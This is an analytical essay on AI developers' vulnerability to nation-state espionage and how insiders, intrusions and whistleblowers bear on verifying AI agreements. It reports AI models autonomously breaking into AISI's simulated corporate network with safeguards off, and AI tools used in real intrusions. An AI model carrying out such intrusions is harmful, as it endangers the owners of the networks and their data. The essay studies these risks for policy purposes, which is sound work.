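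On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies "at or just below" level 3, which some summaries shortened to "below". Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has looked into both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3.

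Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about precision. Outsiders can interview former staff and examine what a company exposes to the internet, but they may miss internal controls or wrongly assume that a control works. Press accounts do not explain how the assessors reached their grades. Faisal includes no reply from OpenAI and notes that Reuters could not verify the report.

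The exact grade matters less than the distance to level 4, and Anthropic does not seem to dispute that. In a risk report published in August, it said its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using chains of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, met that standard.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that, to improve security, Rosen recommends isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving employees less access. These measures would all slow research, so a developer in a race has an incentive to postpone them. A restraint agreement could reduce that pressure and make the measures easier to adopt. But isolating networks would also shut out foreign intelligence services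 that were using their access to check compliance.

RAND's scale grades the protection of model weights, but a developer could guard those well while its staff discussed unpublished research over compromised phones. That research is becoming more attractive to spies. Faisal reports that on 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption systems. A foreign intelligence service would want those discoveries even if it had no interest in AI policy.

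### Open to rivals, closed to criminals

Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI projects to remain vulnerable to rival states, but also call for strong information security to keep the weights of powerful models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Security at exactly level 3 would seem to satisfy both demands, since it would stop a crime syndicate but not a determined government. According to the December assessments, the two leading American developers are already close to that level.

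One problem with this arrangement is that a government's secret ways into a network can leak. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. A month later, attackers used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. If a state keeps a flaw secret to monitor an AI developer, criminals could obtain it in the same way.

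Theft by states also creates more copies to protect. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of losing its model to a criminal group. If three governments steal copies and each has the same independent chance of losing its copy, the yearly chance that criminals get the model rises to about 19%. Intelligence services may guard a stolen model better than its developer did, but the developer would have no say in how they guard it.

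A more promising approach is to protect the weights as strictly as possible and leave other things exposed. MAIM requires rivals to be able to see a dangerous project and stop it, and they can do both without a copy of the model. A state can learn about a project from satellite images or inspections, and it can threaten power lines and cooling equipment, which good information security does not hide. On this reading, the two aims are compatible, but states would have to stop treating the theft of weights as acceptable. They would also have to rule out attacks that tamper with weights from inside the network, since anyone who can rewrite the file can probably read it.

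This would leave states with cruder methods. Cutting the power to a data centre is overt sabotage, a step more escalatory than the covert methods that Hendrycks and colleagues value for causing little diplomatic trouble. Monitoring would also become harder, because job lists and training logs are usually on the networks that a developer would isolate to protect its weights. Agreed inspections could provide this information instead, though states that accepted them would have less need of MAIM.

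### How AI changes the cost of breaking in

The gap between what criminals and governments can do also depends on how much hacking skill costs. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network and the hardest such test the institute has built. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier test on a small, weakly defended network.

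AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the fictional company does sensitive commercial research and has separate Windows domains for corporate work, management and research. Unlike earlier tests, this one had no deliberately planted way in. A model began on a computer connected to the network, without a password for any of the domains. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research domain's administrator password, which would let it take control of the Windows systems there.

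| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Without help, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

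RAND gives its weakest attacker, the amateur, a budget of up to $1,000, enough for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison is crude because AISI tested the model with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, and an amateur can buy only the public version, which has them on. But a state that stole the weights could probably remove the safeguards, and would then have a very capable tool for its next intrusion.

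Several conditions made the network easier to attack than AISI intended. Zorz reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether models can break into a network, and stronger evidence about what they can do once inside. Automated protection was running, but no people or AI agents were watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one important Windows defence for technical reasons. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

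The task ended once a model had the administrator's password hash. The model did not have to carry a terabyte past a limit on outgoing data, or stay hidden for months as a monitor or saboteur would. A real developer would also have a security team, which would have many chances to notice something odd during 15 hours of experiments. But real companies have employees who click on malicious links and old systems that nobody has removed, and Zero Energy had neither. AISI also expects that larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results.

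The test left out the cloud, where most companies keep much of their work. Evidence from real attacks suggests that the cloud does not offer much protection. CyberScoop, summarising an Anthropic report, describes an attack that went from one stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. According to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026), hackers used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September as part of a bug-hunting programme.

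Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured how well the model could find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges graded "Hard", compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra might therefore still struggle to break into a developer that has fixed the easier flaws, although it is no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

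In real attacks, AI has so far given attackers more speed than new abilities. In November, the NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None of the attacks exploited new weaknesses. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, expects AI to favour attackers for now because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker can let an AI agent experiment on someone else's network, but a defender who lets one experiment on their own may break a system that customers depend on.

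AI developers are therefore likely to face more intrusions by more parties. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000, well within the budget RAND attributes to a crime syndicate. A government could afford to continuously test every supplier and contractor of every rival developer. Many of those attempts would fail, and developers would discover some of the rest. A level 3 defence designed to stop ten human experts may not stop ten experts with several hundred AI agents. If it doesn't, the gap in capability between criminals and governments that MAIM depends on would shrink or disappear.

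### Evidence of intrusions in both directions

The best-documented case of a government breaking into a rival's technology company is Shotgiant, an operation by the US National Security Agency (NSA) against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that now also designs AI chips. The *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* published details in March 2014, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The NSA had entered Huawei's servers. Its aims included finding out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military and learning enough about its equipment to spy on the countries that bought it. *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had copied source code for Huawei products. American officials said they did not pass stolen secrets to American companies. Even if that is true, the NSA used the same operation to investigate a suspicion and to acquire technical knowledge for later attacks.

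Chinese authorities have since made many unproven accusations. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of stealing information from staff phones at China's National Time Service Centre, then entering the centre's internal network and trying to reach the system that supplies precise time. If the account is accurate, the intruders began by reading messages and reached a position where they could have caused serious disruption.

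The closest Chinese complaint of intrusion into an AI developer dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale attacks on its service. Chinese state media quoted a security company as saying that the attacks came from American internet addresses. Such addresses are poor evidence of who was responsible, because attackers routinely work through other people's computers. The attacks also seem to have involved flooding the service with traffic and guessing passwords, which is different from quietly searching for secrets. More recently, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a growing threat, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

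Americans have also made many accusations. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it detected a campaign in which attackers used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, and succeeded in a few cases. It attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could see how the attackers used its product, so it was well placed to describe their methods, but its attribution to the Chinese state is harder for outsiders to check.

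On 4 December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several government agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). In November, the NCSC had named Artex as the attack framework receiving the most attention. Artex is widely used, so its presence does little to identify the attackers, and the attribution must rest on other evidence.

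None of these cases shows a government copying the weights of a leading AI model or checking a promise about AI. Successful operations may remain secret, and governments have no binding promises about AI development to check. The developers are nevertheless preparing for state attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Former intelligence officers know how such operations work, but hiring them may also make it harder for Beijing to separate searching OpenAI's network from spying on the American government.

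## Recruited insiders, defectors and whistleblowers

An intelligence service can also gain access to a developer through its staff. Suppose an engineer in state A notices that a training run is using ten times as many operations as the company declared. The engineer could tell a case officer from state B's intelligence service, move to B and tell the authorities there, or tell an inspector through a channel that both governments have approved. B learns the same fact in each case, but the engineer's choice affects what else B obtains and how A reacts.

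A recruited agent stays in their job while secretly working for a foreign service, which decides what to ask for. An agent who starts by reporting the size of training runs may be asked for source code a month later, and may be afraid to refuse because the service could expose them. In 2019, American prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of passing users' private information to Saudi officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*). In 2022, a jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a foreign agent. He had accepted a luxury watch and large payments.

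A defector here means a person who changes sides, not a state that breaks an agreement. Defectors leave the country and tell another government what they know. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing, ideally through a channel that limits what they may disclose and protects them afterwards.

| | Recruited agent | Defector | Whistleblower using a protected channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls them | A foreign intelligence service | Usually nobody until they leave, then the host government has great influence | Nobody, though the channel has rules |
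| What else they can take | Anything their job gives access to, for years | Whatever they can carry or remember | Very little, if the channel accepts only reports of violations |
| Value for monitoring | Can report new violations as they happen | Can explain the past in detail, but the knowledge goes out of date | Can report a violation and answer agreed questions |
| How the employer's state treats them | As a spy | As a traitor | As a protected witness, if it keeps its word |

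A state may treat a whistleblower as a spy if there is no protected channel for reporting. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and a description of its weapons work to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. His supporters consider him a whistleblower. He could not have reported a treaty violation, because Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

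### The arithmetic of secrecy

Large projects are hard to keep secret because a single person can reveal them. Suppose that all 287 people whom OpenAI credited on GPT-4 in 2023 had known of a violation, and that each had a 1% chance of disclosing it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would keep quiet is 0.99^287, or about 6%, so there is about a 94% chance that at least one would talk. If only 20 people knew, the chance that at least one would talk would be about 18%.

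If n people know a secret and each independently discloses it with probability p, the chance that at least one discloses it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| People who know | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |

Nobody has measured p for AI developers, and the table shows that the result depends heavily on it. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the same security department vets all the staff, the same surveillance system monitors them, and they all face the same threat of prison. Suppose there is a 50% chance that these precautions work perfectly and nobody talks, and a 50% chance that they work badly and each person talks with probability 2%. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance of at least one disclosure from 287 people falls from 94% to about 50%. Adding more people barely raises that chance,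 because none of them would talk if the precautions worked.

A violator can also limit how many people know about the violation. Someone who cleans training data may not know how many chips the run uses or what the government declared. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the declarations that relate to their own work. An engineer who knows nothing of a violation may still know that a declaration is wrong. They also point out that different violations need different accomplices. A hidden data centre involves builders, maintenance staff, chip suppliers and accountants, none of whom appear in a list of a model's contributors.

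If AI agents did most of the experiments and coding, 20 people might be able to run a project that once needed 287, and each would need a 13% chance of talking to bring the chance that at least one talks back to 94%. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as executives, data-centre staff and those who oversee the AI systems. They also raise the possibility of training the AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could order someone to remove that training, but that person would then know something was wrong. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that a few years of research could probably make the models of the time refuse to break international agreements, but warned that this might be extremely difficult for much more capable models.

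The same formula applies to false reports. If each of 287 employees has a 0.1% chance per year of making a mistaken or malicious accusation, an honest developer will face at least one such accusation in about a quarter of years. A single report should therefore prompt an investigation, and a second report from someone who has never met the first accuser is much stronger evidence.

### The atomic spies

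Soviet intelligence had that advantage when it spied on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, and Theodore Hall, an American who joined the Los Alamos laboratory at 18, each supplied the design of the plutonium implosion bomb without knowing that the other was a spy. The bomb used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it could sustain a runaway chain reaction.

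The second copy was valuable because the Soviet Union had to consider that the first might be American disinformation. The project's leaders had reason to believe they would be executed if the first test failed. With two matching accounts, they could be more confident, and they copied the American design for the test in August 1949.

*Spies* (2009), by the historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, estimates that Soviet agents took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, including plant designs for Oak Ridge, where the United States enriched uranium. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235. Even if the United States had made a promise about the bomb, hardly any of this would have helped the Soviet Union check it. Moscow needed only a few sentences from one well-placed source to learn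 that a bomb project existed, and the rest was useful mainly for building a bomb.

Fuchs confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. The main evidence against him came from decrypted Soviet cables, and the United States did not want to reveal in court that it could read them. A state with secret evidence of a treaty violation could face the same problem.

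### Pasechnik and Alibek

Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, a treaty violation that other members had been unable to prove. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other civilian products.

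Western governments had suspicions but no proof. In 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The United States suspected an accident with a weapon, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible because anthrax infects livestock.

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris. He described a programme much larger than Western agencies had believed. The British and American governments privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything, but the experts left convinced that the work was offensive. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Later that year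 Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected to the United States, where he took the name Ken Alibek. He confirmed much of Pasechnik's account and added much about how the organisation worked.

Fuchs and Hall helped a state build a weapon, whereas Pasechnik and Alibek revealed that a state was building weapons it had renounced. The defectors were useful because they knew what the buildings were for. A fermenter, the tank in which microbes grow, can be used in a vaccine plant or a weapons plant, and a satellite photograph doesn't show which. An insider at an AI developer could also explain the purpose of a training run or say whether managers were deliberately hiding it.

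The case is less encouraging about how quickly insiders expose a violation. More than 14 years passed between the treaty taking effect and Pasechnik's defection, although Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. If 30,000 people had known about the violation, then by the formula above, even a 50% chance that they would all stay silent would require each person's chance of talking to be about 1 in 43,000. Many of the staff probably knew too little to expose anything, and those who did know lived under close surveillance and could rarely travel. A state-controlled AI project could easily reproduce both conditions.

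Defectors can also take dangerous knowledge with them. Pasechnik and Alibek knew how to make biological weapons, so Britain and the United States acquired that expertise along with the evidence of a violation. A researcher who fled an AI developer to report an illegal training run would know how the developer trained its models, and the host government would be tempted to ask about those methods.

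Some defectors lie. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, relied on this claim in making the case for war at the United Nations in February 2003. No such laboratories existed, and in 2011 the engineer admitted he had made them up. Powell had also cited other human sources, which made the story seem better confirmed than it was. Agreement between sources adds confidence only if each had separate access to the facts.

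### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

The best-documented theft by an insider at an AI developer is Linwei Ding's. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 to work on its data centre software. From spring 2022 to spring 2023, he copied text from internal documents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, the government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages in total. That is more pages than Soviet agents took from the Manhattan Project, though page counts are a poor measure of value.

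In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that a defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of such proof but let the theft counts stand, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

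The problem was largely timing. Ding had founded his own company in China, and prosecutors had evidence from September and October 2023 that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies. But he had finished copying the files by April 2023, and Chhabria doubted that his later plans could show what he had wanted when he copied them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which hardly suggests a professional intelligence operation.

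On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, along with a Chinese start-up investor called MiraclePlus and three related funds (China Money Network, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*). The law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who benefit from a significant theft, whether or not a government was involved. Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

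The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large models. They would have been useful to a company building a similar system, but a foreign government could probably have learned little from them about whether Google had exceeded a limit on training. Investigators had Ding's files, accounts and business plans, and two years to prepare for trial, but still could not prove a link to the Chinese state. A government that has just discovered an insider will usually know much less.

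The more recent case at OpenAI is unresolved. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked at the company since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say that cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room several times, that he had no permission to enter it, and that security staff later found a similar device in his bag. Federal officers arrested him on 9 October.

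Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have pointed to some connections with the Saudi state, including his frequent contact with a member of the royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also say that the Saudi government originally paid for one-way tickets for his wife and baby, and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked their flights after a cancellation. The defence replies that the service member is a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

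None of these connections shows that anyone directed him to plant a recorder. On 24 November, a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). The defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors responded that they were still investigating.

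A recorder in that room could have picked up both compliance evidence and secrets, whoever planted it. Executives planning to break an agreement might discuss the plan and research results in the same meeting. Unlike an agent at a keyboard, who can choose what to copy, a microphone records whatever people say, so even an intelligence service that wanted only compliance evidence would collect the rest.

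### What it costs to watch the staff

AI developers have tightened internal security. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve watching employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has told investors that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that state-backed actors may pressure employees after they join.

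China has tried to limit its researchers' contact with foreigners. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

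These precautions are reasonable defences against theft, but they also make violations harder to discover. Pasechnik could defect because his employer sent him to Paris. If a government keeps its researchers at home, monitors their messages and tells each of them as little as possible, p and n both fall in the formula above. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting trade secrets or hiding a forbidden project, because an honest state would want most of the same measures.

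Counterintelligence can also do serious harm to innocent people. Suppose a developer with 2,000 employees has four foreign agents among them, and a screening method flags 80% of agents and 5% of everyone else. It would flag about three agents and 100 innocent people. Investigators who then concentrated on one nationality would still have mostly innocent suspects, and would miss agents of other nationalities. Fuchs, Hall and Nunn May spied for the Soviet Union but were not Soviet citizens, and Abouammo was an American.

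In 2018, the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage under which it prosecuted several academics of Chinese descent. Some cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor. The department ended the programme in 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities around that time, and 42% said they were afraid to conduct research. In the Ding case, the defence argued that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. The judge rejected that claim in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

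American AI developers have particular reason to worry about driving researchers away, because many of their best grew up in China. Losing such people to a rival can help it more than spying would. In 1950, the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech whom officials suspected of being a communist. It kept him under restrictions for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

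Suspicion may also reduce honest reporting. An engineer who feels watched because of their nationality is unlikely to contact a foreign inspector, or even their own government, about a suspicious training run.

### Whistleblowing across borders

Most existing legal protection covers only reports made within the whistleblower's own country. California's frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or company managers. Federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to American officials or a lawyer to report a crime. Neither law covers an engineer who tells China that an American developer has broken an international agreement. The engineer's actions might even meet the definition of economic espionage, the charge that Ding's prosecutors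 failed to prove, since a person who knowingly gives a foreign inspector a trade secret may well know that it will benefit a foreign government.

A whistleblower programme between rivals would therefore need each state to change its own laws. Scher and Thiergart consider such programmes likely to be effective and note that they have strong precedents. These precedents are mostly domestic, however, with the whistleblower and the regulator belonging to the same country. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, with each reward worth 10% to 30% of the fine the tip helped secure.

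Baker and colleagues describe a possible international version, in which the monitored state would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the monitoring side had secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit did not give a whistleblower away. Encrypted messages would not be safe enough, because the monitored state might bug its employees' computers or film them.

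Inside, an employee would sit at a computer that contained the developer's declarations, such as its training code and how it had divided its chips among projects. The employee would read the parts about their own work and tell the inspector whether they were accurate. Representatives of both sides would watch the employee but could not see the screen. The inspector could take away only a checksum of the files, to confirm that the developer had made the same declarations elsewhere.

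The two states would agree on the questions in advance, and employees could tell their own government if an inspector pressed for anything else. Employees could describe a violation and suggest where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. Baker and colleagues also propose asylum and rewards, with rewards paid only after a tip is independently confirmed, to discourage false accusations.

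If each of 287 employees only answered yes or no to whether the declarations were accurate, the inspectors would learn at most 287 bits, or 36 bytes. Very little could leak this way, but the inspectors would also have no documents to prove a violation. They could treat the answers as leads, as nuclear inspectors already do with intelligence agencies' tips about undeclared sites (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

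A rival government could reasonably object that offering employees money and asylum amounts to recruitment. Intelligence services offer their agents the same things, and an engineer who accepted asylum would bring years of technical knowledge. Private interviews would also give inspectors a chance to identify employees who are unhappy, in debt or eager to leave. An inspector could keep to the approved questions and pass these impressions to an intelligence service, which could approach the employee months later. The rule that employees may report improper questions wouldn't help much, because someone who had agreed to become an agent wouldn't report the approach.

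China would have recent evidence for its suspicions. In May 2025, the CIA published two videos in Mandarin that encouraged Chinese officials to contact the agency. American officials would probably be just as suspicious of a Chinese-run building near OpenAI's offices that every senior researcher had to visit.

As a compromise, inspectors from neutral countries could run the building and tell the rival government only that a report justifies an inspection. The monitored state could also ban the other side from employing or paying its AI researchers for several years, apart from rewards that the neutral inspectors approve. Asylum is harder to give up, because a whistleblower whose government ordered the violation can't rely on it for protection. A neutral country could offer asylum instead, which would keep the rival from getting the whistleblower's technical knowledge unless the whistleblower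 later chose to share it.

These changes would make it easier to tell a whistleblower from an agent, but a government determined to cheat could still refuse to send the people who know about the cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the visitors against published papers and social media profiles, and testing whether they have the knowledge their jobs require. If the state sent impostors, any of them could reveal the deception. But automated research makes smaller teams possible, and a team of 20 loyal researchers who had stopped publishing would be difficult to find this way.

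## How a discovered operation is interpreted

When a developer finds an implant or catches an agent, its government has to decide what the operation was for and can't rely on the other side's explanation.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state responds by protecting itself, which alarms the first, and the two can drift into a conflict that neither wanted. Reviewers for ISSF, a forum on security studies, trace the concept to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A tank division, for example, can guard a border or cross it, so it alarms neighbours more than a city wall, which can't be used to invade.

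Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) extended the idea to hacking. Lawfare's review divides the argument into three parts. A state that may one day want to attack a network has to break into it in advance. A state that only wants to defend itself also benefits from breaking into other states' networks. And states see intrusions into their own networks as threatening, whatever the purpose. Two states that wish each other no harm may therefore hack each other, and each may take the other's hacking as a sign of hostility.

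Buchanan's main example of a defensive intrusion comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The NSA used the code name BYZANTINE CANDOR for a group of Chinese hackers who broke into American networks. NSA hackers traced the group and got into five of the computers it worked from. They found information on the group's future targets, including senior White House officials and employees of defence contractors, along with the source code of its tools. American defenders could use this to block attacks. But if the Chinese operators had noticed, they would have seen a rival agency copying their secret source code, which an agency planning an attack might also do.

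States tolerate some network intrusions because they count as intelligence work, which governments have long accepted to some degree. Buchanan points out that a country could also defend itself better by stationing soldiers on a rival's territory to watch for an invasion, but the rival would regard that as an invasion. Tolerance for network intrusions has limits because an intruder who is only reading files today may be able to do damage tomorrow. The Modern War Institute's review, *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, adds that intentions "can change overnight", so states assume the worst when they find an intruder and respond with more intrusions of their own.

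*The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell* responds to the objection that hacking skills are so unevenly distributed that finding one intruder hardly changes how much a state fears its rivals. It replies that closely matched states still face the cybersecurity dilemma. The objection is weak for the United States and China because they are fairly closely matched in both hacking and AI.

An intruder at an AI developer may already have done most of the harm by reading a page of research notes, whereas the NSA's intrusion in Buchanan's example would have alarmed the Chinese mainly because of what the NSA might do next.

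### When retaliation pays

Suppose state A finds an intruder from state B in a developer's network. A thinks there is a 70% chance that the intruder was monitoring compliance and a 30% chance that it was stealing. The traces fit both explanations equally well, so they do not change these probabilities. A can ignore the intrusion or retaliate, for example by imposing sanctions or suspending the agreement. The table shows how bad each outcome would be for A. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

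| | The intruder was a monitor | The intruder was a thief |
|---|---|---|
| **A ignores it** | 0 | 100 |
| **A retaliates** | 20 | 0 |

Ignoring the intruder has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, while retaliating has an expected loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14. A therefore retaliates, even though it thinks monitoring is more than twice as likely as theft.

If q is the probability of theft, retaliation has the lower expected loss when 100q > 20(1 − q), or q > 1/6. New evidence therefore changes A's decision only if it lowers q below 1/6. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is L times as likely under monitoring as under theft divides the odds of theft by L. Those odds start at 3 to 7 and must fall below 1 to 5, so L must be greater than 15/7, or about 2.14.

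The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Retaliation pays if theft is likelier than | L needed for A to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 2.14 |
| Ignoring a thief costs 1,000 | 2% | 21.4 |
| A starts with a 50% probability of theft | 17% | 5 |
| Retaliating against a monitor costs 100 | 50% | No evidence needed |
| Retaliation saves only 40 of the 100 that a thief costs | 33% | No evidence needed |

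Hendrycks and colleagues' view of superintelligence points towards the second row, because if stolen research could decide who builds it first, even a small chance of theft would justify a strong reaction.

The last row, by contrast, favors restraint. In the original example, retaliation cancels the whole cost of the theft, but sanctions can't retrieve copied weights. They may deter the next theft or make the stolen model harder to use. If those benefits are worth only 40, A should hold back at a 30% probability of theft. Governments under pressure to respond may not consider how much retaliation would achieve.

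A could also close the intruder's access and complain in private, which has smaller downsides than either option in the table. Almost any developer would close the access anyway, so the example is about what the government does after that.

### Evidence that a thief would find hard to fake

Suppose the developer's logs show that the intruder read the list of computing jobs but never opened the storage that holds the model. If 90% of monitors would leave such a record, this evidence is strong enough to stop A from retaliating only if fewer than 42% of thieves would leave the same record.

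When a developer finds an intruder who has not taken the model's weights, the length of the intrusion helps show whether the purpose was monitoring or theft. In the first week, a thief may still be searching for the model, so most thieves would leave the same record as a monitor. After six months with administrator rights, few thieves who wanted the weights would have left them alone. To imitate a monitor for that long, a thief would have to postpone the theft and risk losing access in the meantime.

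Even this record would not rule out the theft of algorithmic secrets or preparations for sabotage, since neither requires copying the weights.

Other evidence is easier to fake. A thief could begin with a reassuringly limited implant, such as one that can read only job lists, because many implants can download new parts later. A thief's government could also easily do what A might expect of a monitor and act on what it learned, perhaps by asking about an odd declaration at the next meeting of the parties.

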